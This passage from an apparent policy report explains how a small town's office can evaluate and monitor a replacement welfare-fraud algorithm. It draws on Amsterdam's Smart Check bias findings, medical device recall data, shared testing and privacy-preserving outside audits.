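Amsterdam shows why the office has to count every group. Someone who watched only for bias against migrants, the fault in the original model, would have missed the pilot's bias against women. Changes to the system also matter because each one can undo a repair. *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* followed 373 devices through 10,766 approved modifications, about 29 each, and found more recalls among devices with more modifications. Devices that companies modify often may also be more complicated, so the modifications may not have caused the recalls. The office should still rerun its saved cases after each update, since this takes little effort.

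Each count needs a limit and a named person who must act when the successor exceeds it. Even a national regulator can struggle with this. In *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), GAO, which audits for the US Congress, called on the FDA and its parent department to address limitations in how they oversee recalls. The device figures also suggest that a few months without problems don't prove much. The office should keep collecting all its counts for at least two or three years, and could then sample less often if nothing has gone wrong.

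### Evaluation on a small budget

A town with 2,000 claims a year can't and shouldn't spend as much as Amsterdam did. If a bad successor led to false accusations at the old model's rate, it would harm 80 people in a year, at a cost of $100,000. With the office's estimates of 40% and 70%, an evaluation would be worth at most $28,000. Ten such towns considering the same product could together justify spending $280,000.

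The towns could share tests of the model itself, such as how it scores seasonal workers with correct and with averaged incomes. Each town would still have to check its own records, cut-off and staff procedure, since the sepsis model's performance varied widely between hospitals. OMB's memorandum tells federal agencies to reuse one another's assessments of AI performance and to keep the effort proportionate to the risk. It also lets buyers who can't inspect a model send test cases to the service and observe its answers, or give the cases to the vendor and get the results back, though the vendor would then be testing its own product.

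Outside auditors can also help, and they don't always need personal data. *The Limits of Ethical AI*, by Lighthouse Reports, explains that privacy law prevented Amsterdam from giving reporters the records of individual applicants. The reporters instead sent their tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned only totals. The tests revealed the bias against parents, which the city had not looked for. But the reporters had to trust the officials, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. An auditor's approval also doesn't replace a trial. Deloitte and several public bodies that Amsterdam consulted all approved Smart Check before the pilot went badly.

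For low-stakes uses, an afternoon of work may be enough. Suppose a town withdraws a tool that sorts incoming post because it kept sending letters to the wrong desk. Someone writes half a page on why this happened, then collects 50 letters that the old tool missorted and 50 that it sorted correctly. A colleague who didn't choose the new product runs them through it. The town agrees to go back to sorting by hand if more than five letters are missorted in a week. This works because staff notice a missorted letter quickly and can easily move it. The stakes are no longer low if the post includes appeals with a legal deadline.

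Fraud detection is never a low-stakes use, even in a small town. Fewer people are at risk there, but each can lose as much as a claimant in a city. A town that can't afford to test whether a product accuses honest people can have its clerks check claims by hand, or join with neighbouring towns before it buys anything.
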